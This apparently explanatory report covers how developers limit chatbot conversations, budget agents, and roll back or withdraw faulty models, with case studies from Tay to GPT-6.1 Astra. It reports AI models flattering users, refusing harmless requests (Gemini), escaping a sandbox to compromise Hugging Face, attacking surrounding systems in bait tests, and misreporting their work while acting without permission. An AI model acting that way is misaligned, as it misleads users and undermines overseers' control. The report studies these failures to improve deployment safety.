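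Users can easily get around the limit by starting a new conversation. Bing's first rules allowed ten five-turn conversations a day, and its last rules allowed ten 30-turn conversations. Laban and colleagues recommend restarting with a summary when a task goes wrong, because this gives the model all the necessary information in one message. Someone with a delusion can do the same, which would present the delusion to the model in a concise and persuasive form.

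Memory can do this without any effort by the user. If a chatbot has stored the belief that someone is the target of a conspiracy, clearing the conversation doesn't remove it. A developer that relies on turn limits should therefore check what passes into memory, especially since OpenAI found that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse.

A limit can also cut off someone in a crisis. A person who has just described a plan to end their life might read "please start a new topic" as a rejection. Long context seems most dangerous in these conversations, so exempting them from the limit isn't a good solution. The developer could instead clear the model's context but leave the conversation open, give the model a short factual note about the risk, and offer the user a human to talk to. The developer should tell the user about the reset, because an unexplained loss of context may upset them.

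How much a limit inconveniences other users depends on the product. Five turns are usually enough to find a restaurant but rarely enough to edit a novel. A 30-turn limit also prevents the developer from learning from live traffic how the model behaves on turn 60. Trying a higher limit for a weekend, as Microsoft did, is a sensible way to find out, preferably starting with a small, randomly chosen group of users.

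The developer could measure the benefit by randomly assigning users to different limits. It would need to count harm per user over several weeks. Counting harm per conversation would make the limit look better than it is, because the limit would split one harmful 50-turn conversation into ten short ones, several of them harmless.

### Resets, reminders and time limits

A developer can reset the context without capping the number of turns, for example by having the chatbot suggest a new conversation when the subject changes. Parakhin said Bing could automate this, but detecting the change would take an extra call to the model and slow down replies.

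Repeating what the user has said also helps. When Laban and colleagues ended each conversation by restating all the information the user had given, GPT-4o's average score on four tasks rose from 59% to 77%, compared with 93% when it received the complete instruction at the start. Repeating the information at every turn raised the score only to 65%, but this method is more realistic because nobody knows in advance which turn will be the last.

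Better training might make such workarounds unnecessary. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small open models to answer a request spread over several turns as they would if it came in a single turn. The models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models can still do the task over several turns but misread what the user wants, so a developer could also recover much of the lost performance by clarifying the request.

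Lu and colleagues propose limiting persona drift with activation capping, which holds the model's internal activity within its normal range on their assistant scale. In their tests, this reduced harmful replies without making the models less capable. Because it acts during every reply, it could help both early and late in a conversation, and it wouldn't interrupt users. However, the published tests cover open models much smaller than today's leading chatbots.

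In August 2025 OpenAI added messages to long ChatGPT sessions that asked users whether it was a good time for a break. A California law in force since January 2026 requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. Reminders are easy to add and don't cut anyone off. But they don't change the model's context, and the people most absorbed in a conversation are probably the most likely to dismiss them.

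Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it limited these chats to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit gradually, which gave teenagers some time to adjust to losing characters they were attached to.

A daily time limit measures exposure better than a turn limit because it counts all of a user's conversations that day. It still counts an hour of homework the same as an hour of romantic chat, and it works only if the company knows which users are under 18. Teenagers can also switch to another service. Even so, the case for a firm limit is stronger for children than for adults, who can reasonably expect to decide how to spend their time.

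### Budgets for agents

Turns are a poor unit for limiting agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. A user might send one message, "tidy up this project", and the agent might make 300 tool calls in response. At that rate, a 30-turn limit would allow 9,000 calls, any of which could delete a file.

Developers therefore need to limit the agent's work more directly. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* makes similar distinctions in its survey of agent tests, where *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) records limits on turns, tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes), time and cost separately. In such tests a "turn" can mean one step by the agent, with no new message from a user. Each kind of limit catches a different problem:

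| Limit | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | An agent that repeats the same failed action | One destructive command early in the task |
| Tokens | Very long reasoning or a context that keeps growing | Harmful actions that take few words |
| Time | Work that continues for hours after the user has left | Damage done within seconds |
| Cost | Heavy use of paid services | Harm that costs nothing to cause |

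These budgets don't distinguish harmless steps from dangerous ones. A developer could do so by letting an agent read a thousand files freely but requiring approval before it deletes more than ten. The developer also has to decide what happens when a budget runs out. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it in a worse state than finishing would, so the developer should reserve part of the budget for saving the work, undoing incomplete changes and reporting to the user.

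## How fast can a bad model update be withdrawn?

The developer of a hosted chatbot can change its system prompt within hours and return users to an earlier model within about a day. OpenAI did both in April 2025, when it withdrew the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. It took longer to notice the fault and decide to act than to roll back the update.

### How the GPT-4o update got through

OpenAI trains each update to a ChatGPT model partly by reinforcement learning. Several reward signals score the model's answers to a prompt on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The relative weights of the signals shape how the model behaves.

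The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The ratings probably added to the sycophancy, since people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

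*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes how OpenAI chose this version. Engineers built many candidates, kept the few that scored highest for intelligence and safety, and tried those on some users in A/B tests. The clear winner was a version staff called HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and thought it felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

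The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more worried about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that Model Behavior had opened a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and launched HH, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

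OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, so the testers' unease was the only evidence against the launch. The company did not yet treat a model's personality as grounds for blocking a launch. A sycophancy test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

### Five days from launch to rollback

| Date in April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | Began the rollout |
| Friday 25 | Completed it |
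| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 | Monitored usage and feedback, and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended |
| Late on Sunday 27 | Changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 | Began to return users to the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 | Finished the rollback, which took about 24 hours |

Users complained as soon as they got the update. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. The prompt change quickly removed much of the problem. OpenAI took a day to complete the full rollback so that it could keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

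More than three of the five days passed before OpenAI changed anything, so a faster rollback would have helped less than a slower rollout. If OpenAI had kept the update at 1% of users over the weekend, about five million people would have received it, probably enough to produce the same complaints by Sunday. The other 495 million would not have been exposed to the fault.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

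OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. In its first statement, OpenAI had said that it focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

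OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) describes changes to both training and testing. OpenAI scored the model's replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. OpenAI's A/B tests, which had missed sycophancy in April, now measured it. In early tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. However, if OpenAI used the same grader in training and testing, part of the improvement could come from GPT-5 learning that grader's criteria.

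OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the new model did slightly worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance in long simulated conversations, though not by a statistically significant amount. OpenAI then checked live experiments, found no increase in undesirable replies, and released the model while promising to investigate the disparity. OpenAI had also given live-user results more weight than an internal warning in April 2025, but that A/B test had mostly shown that people liked the model. This time, OpenAI checked the live replies for the harm in question.

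OpenAI has also announced at least some subtle changes. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on its developer forum, quotes a notice that GPT-5 was becoming "warmer and friendlier", with small touches such as "Good question". OpenAI said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy and that the change might take up to a day to reach users. It was therefore still changing the chatbot's personality for everyone about as fast as it had in April.

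### From a prompt patch to a shutdown

A developer that finds a fault can choose from a range of corrections. This table runs from the quickest and mildest to the most drastic:

| Correction | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the system prompt | GPT-4o on 27 April 2025 | The trained tendency remains |
| Add or tighten a filter | Extra protection against graphic sexual content in GPT-5.5 Instant | Filters miss subtle faults, such as flattery, and block some harmless replies |
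| Turn off a feature | Switching off memory or web browsing | Works only if the fault depends on that feature |
| Restrict users or usage | Bing Chat's limit of five turns | Those who still have access still meet the fault |
| Return to an older model | GPT-4o on 28 and 29 April 2025 | The older model's faults come back |
| Shut the model down | Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 | Everyone who relied on the model loses it |

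Prompt patches are quick because they don't change the model's weights. But OpenAI noted in the GPT-5 system card that system prompts affect a model's replies less than further training does. A patch is also a new release, and staff who write one in a hurry have little time to test it. Anthropic found with Claude Code that one extra line in a prompt can make a model's work worse.

*Deployment corrections*, the 2023 report by O'Brien and colleagues, sorts the possible responses into five categories:

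- User-based restrictions block particular people or groups, or limit access to an approved list. OpenAI once blocked users in Italy.
- Access frequency limits cap the number of requests, users or applications.
- Capability or feature restrictions include output filters, session resets, a shorter context and limits on what an agent may do unsupervised.
- Use case restrictions prohibit high-stakes applications or cut off tools.
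- Shutdown ranges from taking the model off the market to destroying it. It may also mean a ban on bringing the model back until independent reviewers approve.

Developers can combine these measures. For example, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that if someone used a model to design a dangerous pathogen, the developer could keep the model available only to customers whose safety depends on it and move everyone else to the previous generation. They wrote with catastrophic risks in mind, and their list doesn't include a prompt patch. For a fault like flattery, though, a patch is a reasonable first step while engineers prepare the rollback.

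O'Brien and colleagues also divide the work into four stages, borrowed from cybersecurity: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. During preparation, the developer decides what will trigger a response, writes a response plan, gives each person a role and arranges substitutes for customers to use. The report cites Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, who credited preparation with reducing bureaucracy when the company had to repair Bing Chat. Execution consists of containment, which stops the harm from spreading, and remediation, which removes its cause. OpenAI contained the sycophancy with a prompt patch and a rollback, and addressed its cause by changing the reward signals.

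A shutdown can be faster than a rollback. iClarified's *US Government Forces Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic received the government order about Fable 5 at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026. Willison (2026) was sending the model a short message every minute that evening and lost access at 9:59 p.m., four hours and 38 minutes after the order. The error message directed users to Claude Opus 4.8, which was already running, so Anthropic did not have to bring back a retired model, as a developer might have to after replacing the old version everywhere.

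### Finding room for the old version

A large language model has to be loaded onto a group of specialised chips before it can answer users. Suppose a service uses 1,000 such groups, and each needs 30 minutes to finish its current replies, load the old weights and pass a check. If the developer can take only 5% of the groups out of service at a time, the rollback takes 20 batches, or ten hours.

If the new version has reached only 1% of users, it runs on about ten groups. The other 990 still run the old version and can take over those users within minutes, each handling about 1% more work. A developer can therefore reverse quickly early in a rollout, but it loses much of that ability when it moves the last users to the new version. Keeping some chips loaded with the old version for a few weeks would preserve part of the ability, but those chips would bring in little revenue.

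Companies sometimes run several versions of a model at once. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), paying ChatGPT users got a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol in August, while Codex and ChatGPT Work users stayed on the July version. If the August version had turned out badly, OpenAI would still have had the July one in service, though perhaps without enough chips for all its chat users.

### Memory and unfinished work

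Restoring the old weights does not undo what the new version has already written. A sycophantic model might have stored a note that a user has made a breakthrough in physics. The restored model would read that note in every later conversation and might treat it as fact. The same problem arises when a user reopens a conversation with the withdrawn version, because the restored model receives its flattering replies as context.

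A developer can prepare for a rollback by recording which model version wrote each memory. It could then set aside the memories from the faulty version and have the restored model review them, or ask users which ones to keep. Deleting them all would be simpler, but it would remove things that people had asked the chatbot to remember. For old conversations, the developer could suggest a fresh start and explain why.

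Agents are harder to roll back because one might be halfway through a task, such as moving a company's files, when its model is withdrawn. An older model taking over may not be able to follow the plan, or may lack a tool the task depends on. Willison's requests worked one minute and failed the next, which would have cut off an agent in the middle of a job unless its software could switch to another model.

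If the fault is mild, such as too much flattery, the developer can let running tasks finish and send only new ones to the old version. If the agent may be deleting data without permission, the developer should stop it at once and accept that some work will be left half-finished. A record of each completed step would let a person or another model clean up afterwards, but neither stopping the agent nor letting it finish brings back deleted files or recalls sent emails.

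### Customers who built on one version

Businesses often test their products against one version of a model. A replacement may format its answers differently or refuse requests that the old version accepted. In the forum thread about the warmer GPT-5, a developer about to launch a product built on the model worried that OpenAI was changing it again, and complained that "Great question!" had started to appear.

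A developer has reasons to hesitate before withdrawing a model. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown can break customers' applications and send them to a competitor, and in some industries could lead to deaths. They note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and that Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days. Neither had been available long enough for many others to depend on it. They worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw a model once it is part of many other products.

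Developers can settle the terms of a withdrawal with customers beforehand. Contracts can allow emergency withdrawals, exempt them from guarantees of continuous service and set out refunds. Without that exemption, the guarantee could push a developer to bring a dangerous model back too soon. Customers in safety-critical work can agree on a substitute, such as an older model, ordinary software or a human operator, and the developer should contact these customers first when it withdraws a model.

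The developer also has to know everywhere the model runs. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it kept the model available to other companies through the API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. That was convenient for customers and harmless in an ordinary retirement, but in an emergency it would leave a faulty model running inside products whose users had never heard of it. Cloud companies add another step. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic restored it first on its own platforms, and customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had to wait, according to UC Today's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*.

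### When the old version has the same fault

A rollback works only if the previous version was acceptable. In April 2025, OpenAI restored a version from late March that staff called GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was sycophantic too, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. It did adjust the system prompt of the version that stayed in service.

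Signs of trouble appeared before HH. In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received strange emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress.

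The investigation found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The investigation does not match each case to a version, so we cannot tell how many an earlier model would have prevented. The rollback removed the worst version of GPT-4o, but a milder form of the problem remained over the summer. OpenAI did not replace GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default until it launched GPT-5 on 7 August, 100 days after the rollback ended.

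A developer should run any new test on the old version before returning to it. If the old version also fails, the developer can return to an even earlier one, restore the old version with a patch and a deadline for a proper repair, or withdraw both the old and new versions. In a scenario by O'Brien and colleagues, a company finds that its model has been secretly taking over computing power. The company shuts the model down and does not restore any earlier model until it knows whether that one could do the same.

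### When the weights are already public

Rollback does not work for a model whose weights anyone can download. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their framework because nobody could enforce its restrictions. The publisher can take down the download page, warn users, release a corrected version and ask hosting companies to stop offering the faulty one. These steps help people who want a safer model, but people who prefer the faulty version, or never hear the warning, can keep using it.

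Private weights can raise a similar problem if business partners hold copies. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers record who has the full model and where it runs, and retain control of access wherever they can. If the weights leaked, the model would in effect be published, and the developer could withdraw only its own copy.

The publisher of an open model therefore has to complete any staged rollout before publication, for example by first offering the model as a hosted service for several months. The decision to publish should meet a stricter standard than a decision to give more users access to a hosted model, because the developer can reverse only the second.

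### Users who don't want to lose a model

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) describes the loss of GPT-4o as the biggest single complaint in an online discussion with OpenAI's staff. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that users mourned models they had treated as therapists, friends and romantic partners, and some cancelled their subscriptions.

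Altman relented within days and promised paying subscribers access to GPT-4o. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) dates the announcement of its return to 12 August, five days after the launch. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reports that Altman admitted the company had underestimated how much people valued some of the model's traits, and said it would consider usage when deciding how long to keep the model.

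OpenAI had removed GPT-4o in favour of a newer product, not as an emergency, but the episode shows how hard an emergency withdrawal could be. OpenAI gave paying users GPT-4o back even though it knew that, by its own early measurements, GPT-5 gave those users sycophantic replies only a quarter as often as GPT-4o did.

OpenAI was more careful in its second attempt. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that it had used the complaints to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, had added controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure makes the attachment look rarer than it was, because free users had not been promised the model, and 0.1% of 800 million people is still 800,000. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users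 are building DIY versions* that some users tried to build their own versions as the date approached.

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study which found that some users of AI companions respond with grief when an update changes the companion's personality. A rollback or a strong enough prompt patch also changes the personality, so it can cause the same reaction even if the model keeps its name.

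The users who protest most when a model is withdrawn may also be those a developer should worry about. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a study in which OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users of ChatGPT had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Whether or not heavy use caused this, these users' wish to keep a model is poor evidence that the model is good for them, and withdrawing it suddenly could still hurt them.

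For an ordinary retirement, this is a good argument for notice and a period of overlap. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a similar arrangement, in which organisations can keep selected older models for a limited time while they adapt. When a version is doing serious harm, the developer can't wait, but it can explain what happened and direct people to human support. Acting early also makes the loss smaller. People had used GPT-4o for more than a year when OpenAI removed it, but HH lasted five days, so few can have grown attached to it.

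### What should be shown before a version returns

Companies' safety frameworks tend to be much clearer about what triggers a pause than about what would end it. The governance researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed separate thresholds for pausing and resuming, with the stricter one for resuming, but they leave open what counts as adequate for each dangerous ability. O'Brien and colleagues similarly want an "extremely high bar" for any model that has proved capable of catastrophic failure. If the developer cannot reliably repair such a model, they recommend retiring it permanently.

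If the same failure rate both stops and restarts a release, a version close to that rate could be withdrawn and released repeatedly because of chance variation in the measurements. A stricter standard for restarting makes this less likely. The better reason for a stricter standard is that the burden of proof changes after a withdrawal. The developer needed evidence that the new version was worse than the old one to withdraw it, and should need evidence that the repaired version is no worse than the old one before releasing it.

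A failed repair is easy to mistake for a successful one in a small test. Suppose the old version fails in 10 of every 100,000 conversations and the withdrawn one failed in 20. The developer repairs the withdrawn version and tests it on 10,000 conversations. If the repair did nothing, the developer should expect about two failures, compared with one from the old version. No statistical test could reliably distinguish rates this close in a sample that small, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be almost no evidence of whether the repair worked.

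A proper test might use 300,000 conversations and require at most 20 failures. The old version would average 30 failures and pass only about 4% of the time. A repaired version with a failure rate of 5 per 100,000 would pass about 90% of the time. These figures treat the conversations as independent, so a real test would need more of them. The developer could run most of the test as a deployment simulation, without exposing users to failures, after checking that the simulation reproduces the withdrawn version's real failure rate.

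The developer should also limit the number of repair attempts, because each one gives a useless repair another chance to pass by luck, even with fresh test conversations. Without a limit, the developer would have to make the standard stricter with each attempt or confirm a pass with a second test.

A repair can hide a fault from one test without removing the cause, so the developer needs more than good numbers. It should be able to explain what went wrong, ideally by reproducing the fault and then making it disappear. That was difficult for HH, where several harmless-looking changes did damage only in combination. The developer should also find out why its earlier tests missed the fault and check that the repair has not caused another. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that outside auditors or red teamers take part in this testing.

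Drug trials have a procedure for deciding whether to resume after a pause. O'Brien and colleagues describe how AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly paused trials of Covid vaccines and treatments after participants fell ill. An independent safety board investigates and may recommend that the trial restart, stay stopped or resume slowly with more tests. Regulators then review the recommendation. For one trial, AstraZeneca needed the agreement of regulators in five countries. This process is slow, and the three companies could tolerate the delay more easily than a chatbot developer with hundreds of millions of users waiting. But a developer is under much less pressure if it has returned its users to a sound older version, because those users still have a working chatbot.

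The two recent returns of frontier models were less orderly. In 2026, OpenAI restored limited staff access to its long-running model after testing new safeguards on the replayed incidents described earlier. Those tests are useful evidence, and OpenAI sensibly started with cautious safeguards. OpenAI says it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions without weakening the safeguards. But it had not published a standard beforehand, so outsiders could not tell whether the results had met one or whether OpenAI had decided afterwards that they were good enough.

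Fable 5 came back after 19 days with a new classifier aimed at the technique that had led to its suspension. The decision to restore it also depended on politics. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a "fragile truce" between the company and the Trump administration. The returning models were not identical to the ones Anthropic had withdrawn, as UC Today pointed out, so business customers had reason to repeat their own tests.

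The developer should treat a repaired model as a new release and start again with a small cohort, even if the withdrawn version had already reached everyone. The repair changes the model's weights, prompt or filters, and may have side effects that nobody has seen yet.

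## What happened to staged releases under commercial pressure?

Most of the launches compared here had a trial before the public got the chatbot, but the trial left out the people or conditions that later exposed the fault. GPT-6.1 Astra is an exception, because OpenAI cancelled its release after internal tests. These cases are on record because something went wrong in public or a company admitted it had stopped a release. Faults that engineers quietly fix after an early cohort finds them go unreported, so these cases can't show how often staging works.

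### Tay and Galactica

Microsoft opened Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, to everyone on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay learned partly from what people wrote to it. Within hours, users got it to post racist and antisemitic messages, in some cases by telling it to repeat what they typed. Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours.

Peter Lee, then head of Microsoft's research division, said afterwards that the company had tested Tay in user studies with varied groups and opened it to a wider public once it was comfortable with the results. Microsoft also had a similar chatbot in China, XiaoIce, with about 40 million users. Lee blamed a coordinated attack that the company had not prepared for. Participants in user studies rarely organise attacks, so they could hardly have revealed this weakness, though hostile testers could have. A week later Tay came back online by accident during testing,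 sent its followers a stream of repeated messages, and was taken offline again.

Chatbots were fashionable when Microsoft released Tay in March 2016. Microsoft promoted them at its developer conference that month, and Facebook opened Messenger to them in April. There is no good evidence that Microsoft rushed Tay's release because of either event.

Meta released Galactica, a language model trained on 48 million scientific papers, textbooks and other sources, without any stages. On 15 November 2022, Meta published both a public demonstration and the model's weights. Scientists soon showed on Twitter that the model generated fake references and confident-sounding articles about nonsense, such as the history of bears in space. Meta removed the demonstration on the third day, but the weights stayed available.

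Meta's website had warned that Galactica could make things up, so releasing it to a small group first would have taught Meta little about the fault itself, though it might have shown how badly scientists would react to it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT two weeks later, so Galactica came just before the competitive race that shaped later launches.

### Gemini's pictures of people

On 1 February 2024 Google added image generation to its chatbot Bard, which it renamed Gemini a week later. The feature worked in English in most countries. OpenAI had put its own image generator into ChatGPT the previous October.

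About three weeks after the launch, users began sharing pictures Gemini had drawn of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi uniform and of non-white American founders. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on 22 February, within about two days of the pictures spreading widely. Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive in charge, said Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, for example when someone asked for a footballer, but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. He said the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

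Limiting the launch by language and country did not help expose this fault, since English speakers everywhere ask for historical pictures. Testing a few dozen historical requests before launch would probably have exposed it.

Google expected to restore the feature within weeks, but took until the end of August. This time it released the feature to paying customers first. In the meantime, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had promised staff better launch processes and more testing by people trying to provoke failures.

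### Grok's instructions

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X that answers people who mention it in public posts. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, repeated antisemitic claims and called itself "MechaHitler". Users shared the replies widely, and that afternoon xAI disabled the account's text replies and began deleting the worst posts.

According to xAI's apology four days later, the cause was a change late on 7 July to code that supplied Grok's instructions on X. The change restored old lines that told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so its replies to extremist posts could also be extremist. The faulty instructions were active for 16 hours. Engineers found the lines responsible by testing different versions of the instructions, much as Anthropic later did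 with Claude Code's system prompt.

This explanation may be incomplete. A few days before the incident, xAI had also added a line to Grok's published system prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. The company removed that line on 8 July, but its apology blamed the other instructions.

Nothing in xAI's account suggests that it tried the change on a fraction of replies first. The company had a warning in May, when Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised prompt edit and promised to review such edits and monitor Grok around the clock. The July change still reached every conversation on X at once, like the CrowdStrike and Cloudflare configuration files. xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, the day after the incident, a month before OpenAI launched GPT-5.

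### GPT-6 Astra before its launch

OpenAI had reason to be careful with Astra. In July 2026, models it was testing escaped from their sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted programs, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* reports that OpenAI learned of the breach only when Hugging Face made it public. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks. It then reviewed the interrupted research jobs one at a time to decide which could resume.

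Astra's own abilities caused the next delay. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for the model, the highest level of cyber risk in its safety policy. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk.

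| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Slowed Astra's development and expanded its safety tests |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released it to a limited set of organisations |
| 4 September | Extended it to Pro and Business customers, then to all paying tiers |
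| 10 September | Paused new subscriptions to its $200 plan |

By 1 September OpenAI had some encouraging evidence. It had built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach, and added bait to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went for the bait in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

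### Thirty-six hours from first customers to all paying tiers

The organisations that got Astra on 3 September belonged to Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity programme. OpenAI said that all ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users would follow "over the coming days", according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*. The statement gave a schedule for the wider release but no criteria that the first customers' experience had to meet before it went ahead.

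Pro subscribers, who pay $100 or $200 a month and were used to getting new models on launch day, filled the replies to OpenAI employees' posts on X with complaints. Sam Altman apologised for a "messy" rollout. Free Press Journal reports that he hoped people could use Astra over the weekend but could not promise it. As compensation, OpenAI offered paying users one reset of their usage allowance for each day they went without Astra, starting on 4 September.

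OpenAI left little time between stages when it released GPT-6 Astra. Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, reported on the morning of 4 September, California time, that Pro and Business customers were getting access. By that evening, Altman had announced that Astra was open to every paying tier in Codex and ChatGPT Work, according to *奥尔特曼致歉“GPT-6 Astra AI上线混乱”* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Complaints may have hurried OpenAI, but it had planned to finish the rollout within days anyway.

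The demand was more than OpenAI could serve, so on 10 September it stopped accepting new subscriptions and upgrades to the $200 plan, which allows 20 times as much use as the $20 Plus plan. Thibault Sottiaux, the company's head of product, called this "the smallest step" that would keep access as broad as possible. Existing subscribers were unaffected. OpenAI had also paused Plus subscriptions in November 2023 after a surge in demand (Osmonbekov, 2026, *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*).

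Osmonbekov writes that OpenAI started with a few business customers to gain time to add computing capacity, while 9to5Mac attributes the slow start to Astra's cyber abilities. Both may be true. If capacity was a reason, one day was far too little time to add it, and security firms' usage was a poor guide to how heavily ordinary subscribers would use the model.

### Could a one-day stage have revealed anything?

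It could have revealed common faults in work with tools. In OpenAI's rehearsal on 54,218 coding tasks, the monitor flagged Astra for serious unwanted actions 34 times, or about once in 1,600 tasks. By the rule of three, a developer needs about 4,800 real tasks to be 95% sure of seeing at least one such action. If the tasks were independent, the developer would need about 37,500 with each model to detect a doubling of that rate by comparing Astra with an older model.

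Suppose 100 organisations each ran 400 tasks on the first day, for a total of 40,000. If the rate of flags doubled, there would be about 50, few enough for a small team to read overnight. A day of heavy use by agents can therefore be informative, provided the older model is running alongside and somebody has decided beforehand how many flags would stop the next stage. OpenAI has not published first-day results of this kind.

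Like the vetted users of Claude Mythos Preview, Daybreak organisations could reveal little about ordinary conversations or criminal misuse, even with more tasks. A day was also too short to show slow harms such as dependence.

Two other stages were longer. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, the company's staff had used Astra for weeks before the launch. That is a better test of coding and office work than a day with outside customers. The general release also left out Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, which OpenAI kept for a small group of testers, with other vetted defenders to follow. The staging was therefore strictest for cyber abilities, which worried OpenAI most, and weakest for the slow or personal harms that had caused trouble with GPT-4o.

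Business customers could also stage their own rollout. Astra was off by default for Enterprise accounts, and administrators could start by restricting it to approved websites and applications. This is useful to companies with an IT department, but individual subscribers have nobody to manage the rollout for them.

Astra's rollout was still more gradual than GPT-5's in August 2025. Only paying customers got access to Astra in the first two days. After the GPT-5 launch, Altman told The Verge that OpenAI had learned a lesson about upgrading a product for "hundreds of millions of people in one day", Futurism reports.

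### GPT-6.1 Astra stopped before release

OpenAI planned to launch the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. It was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model had got worse in two respects (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI decided to focus on making later, more capable models safer.

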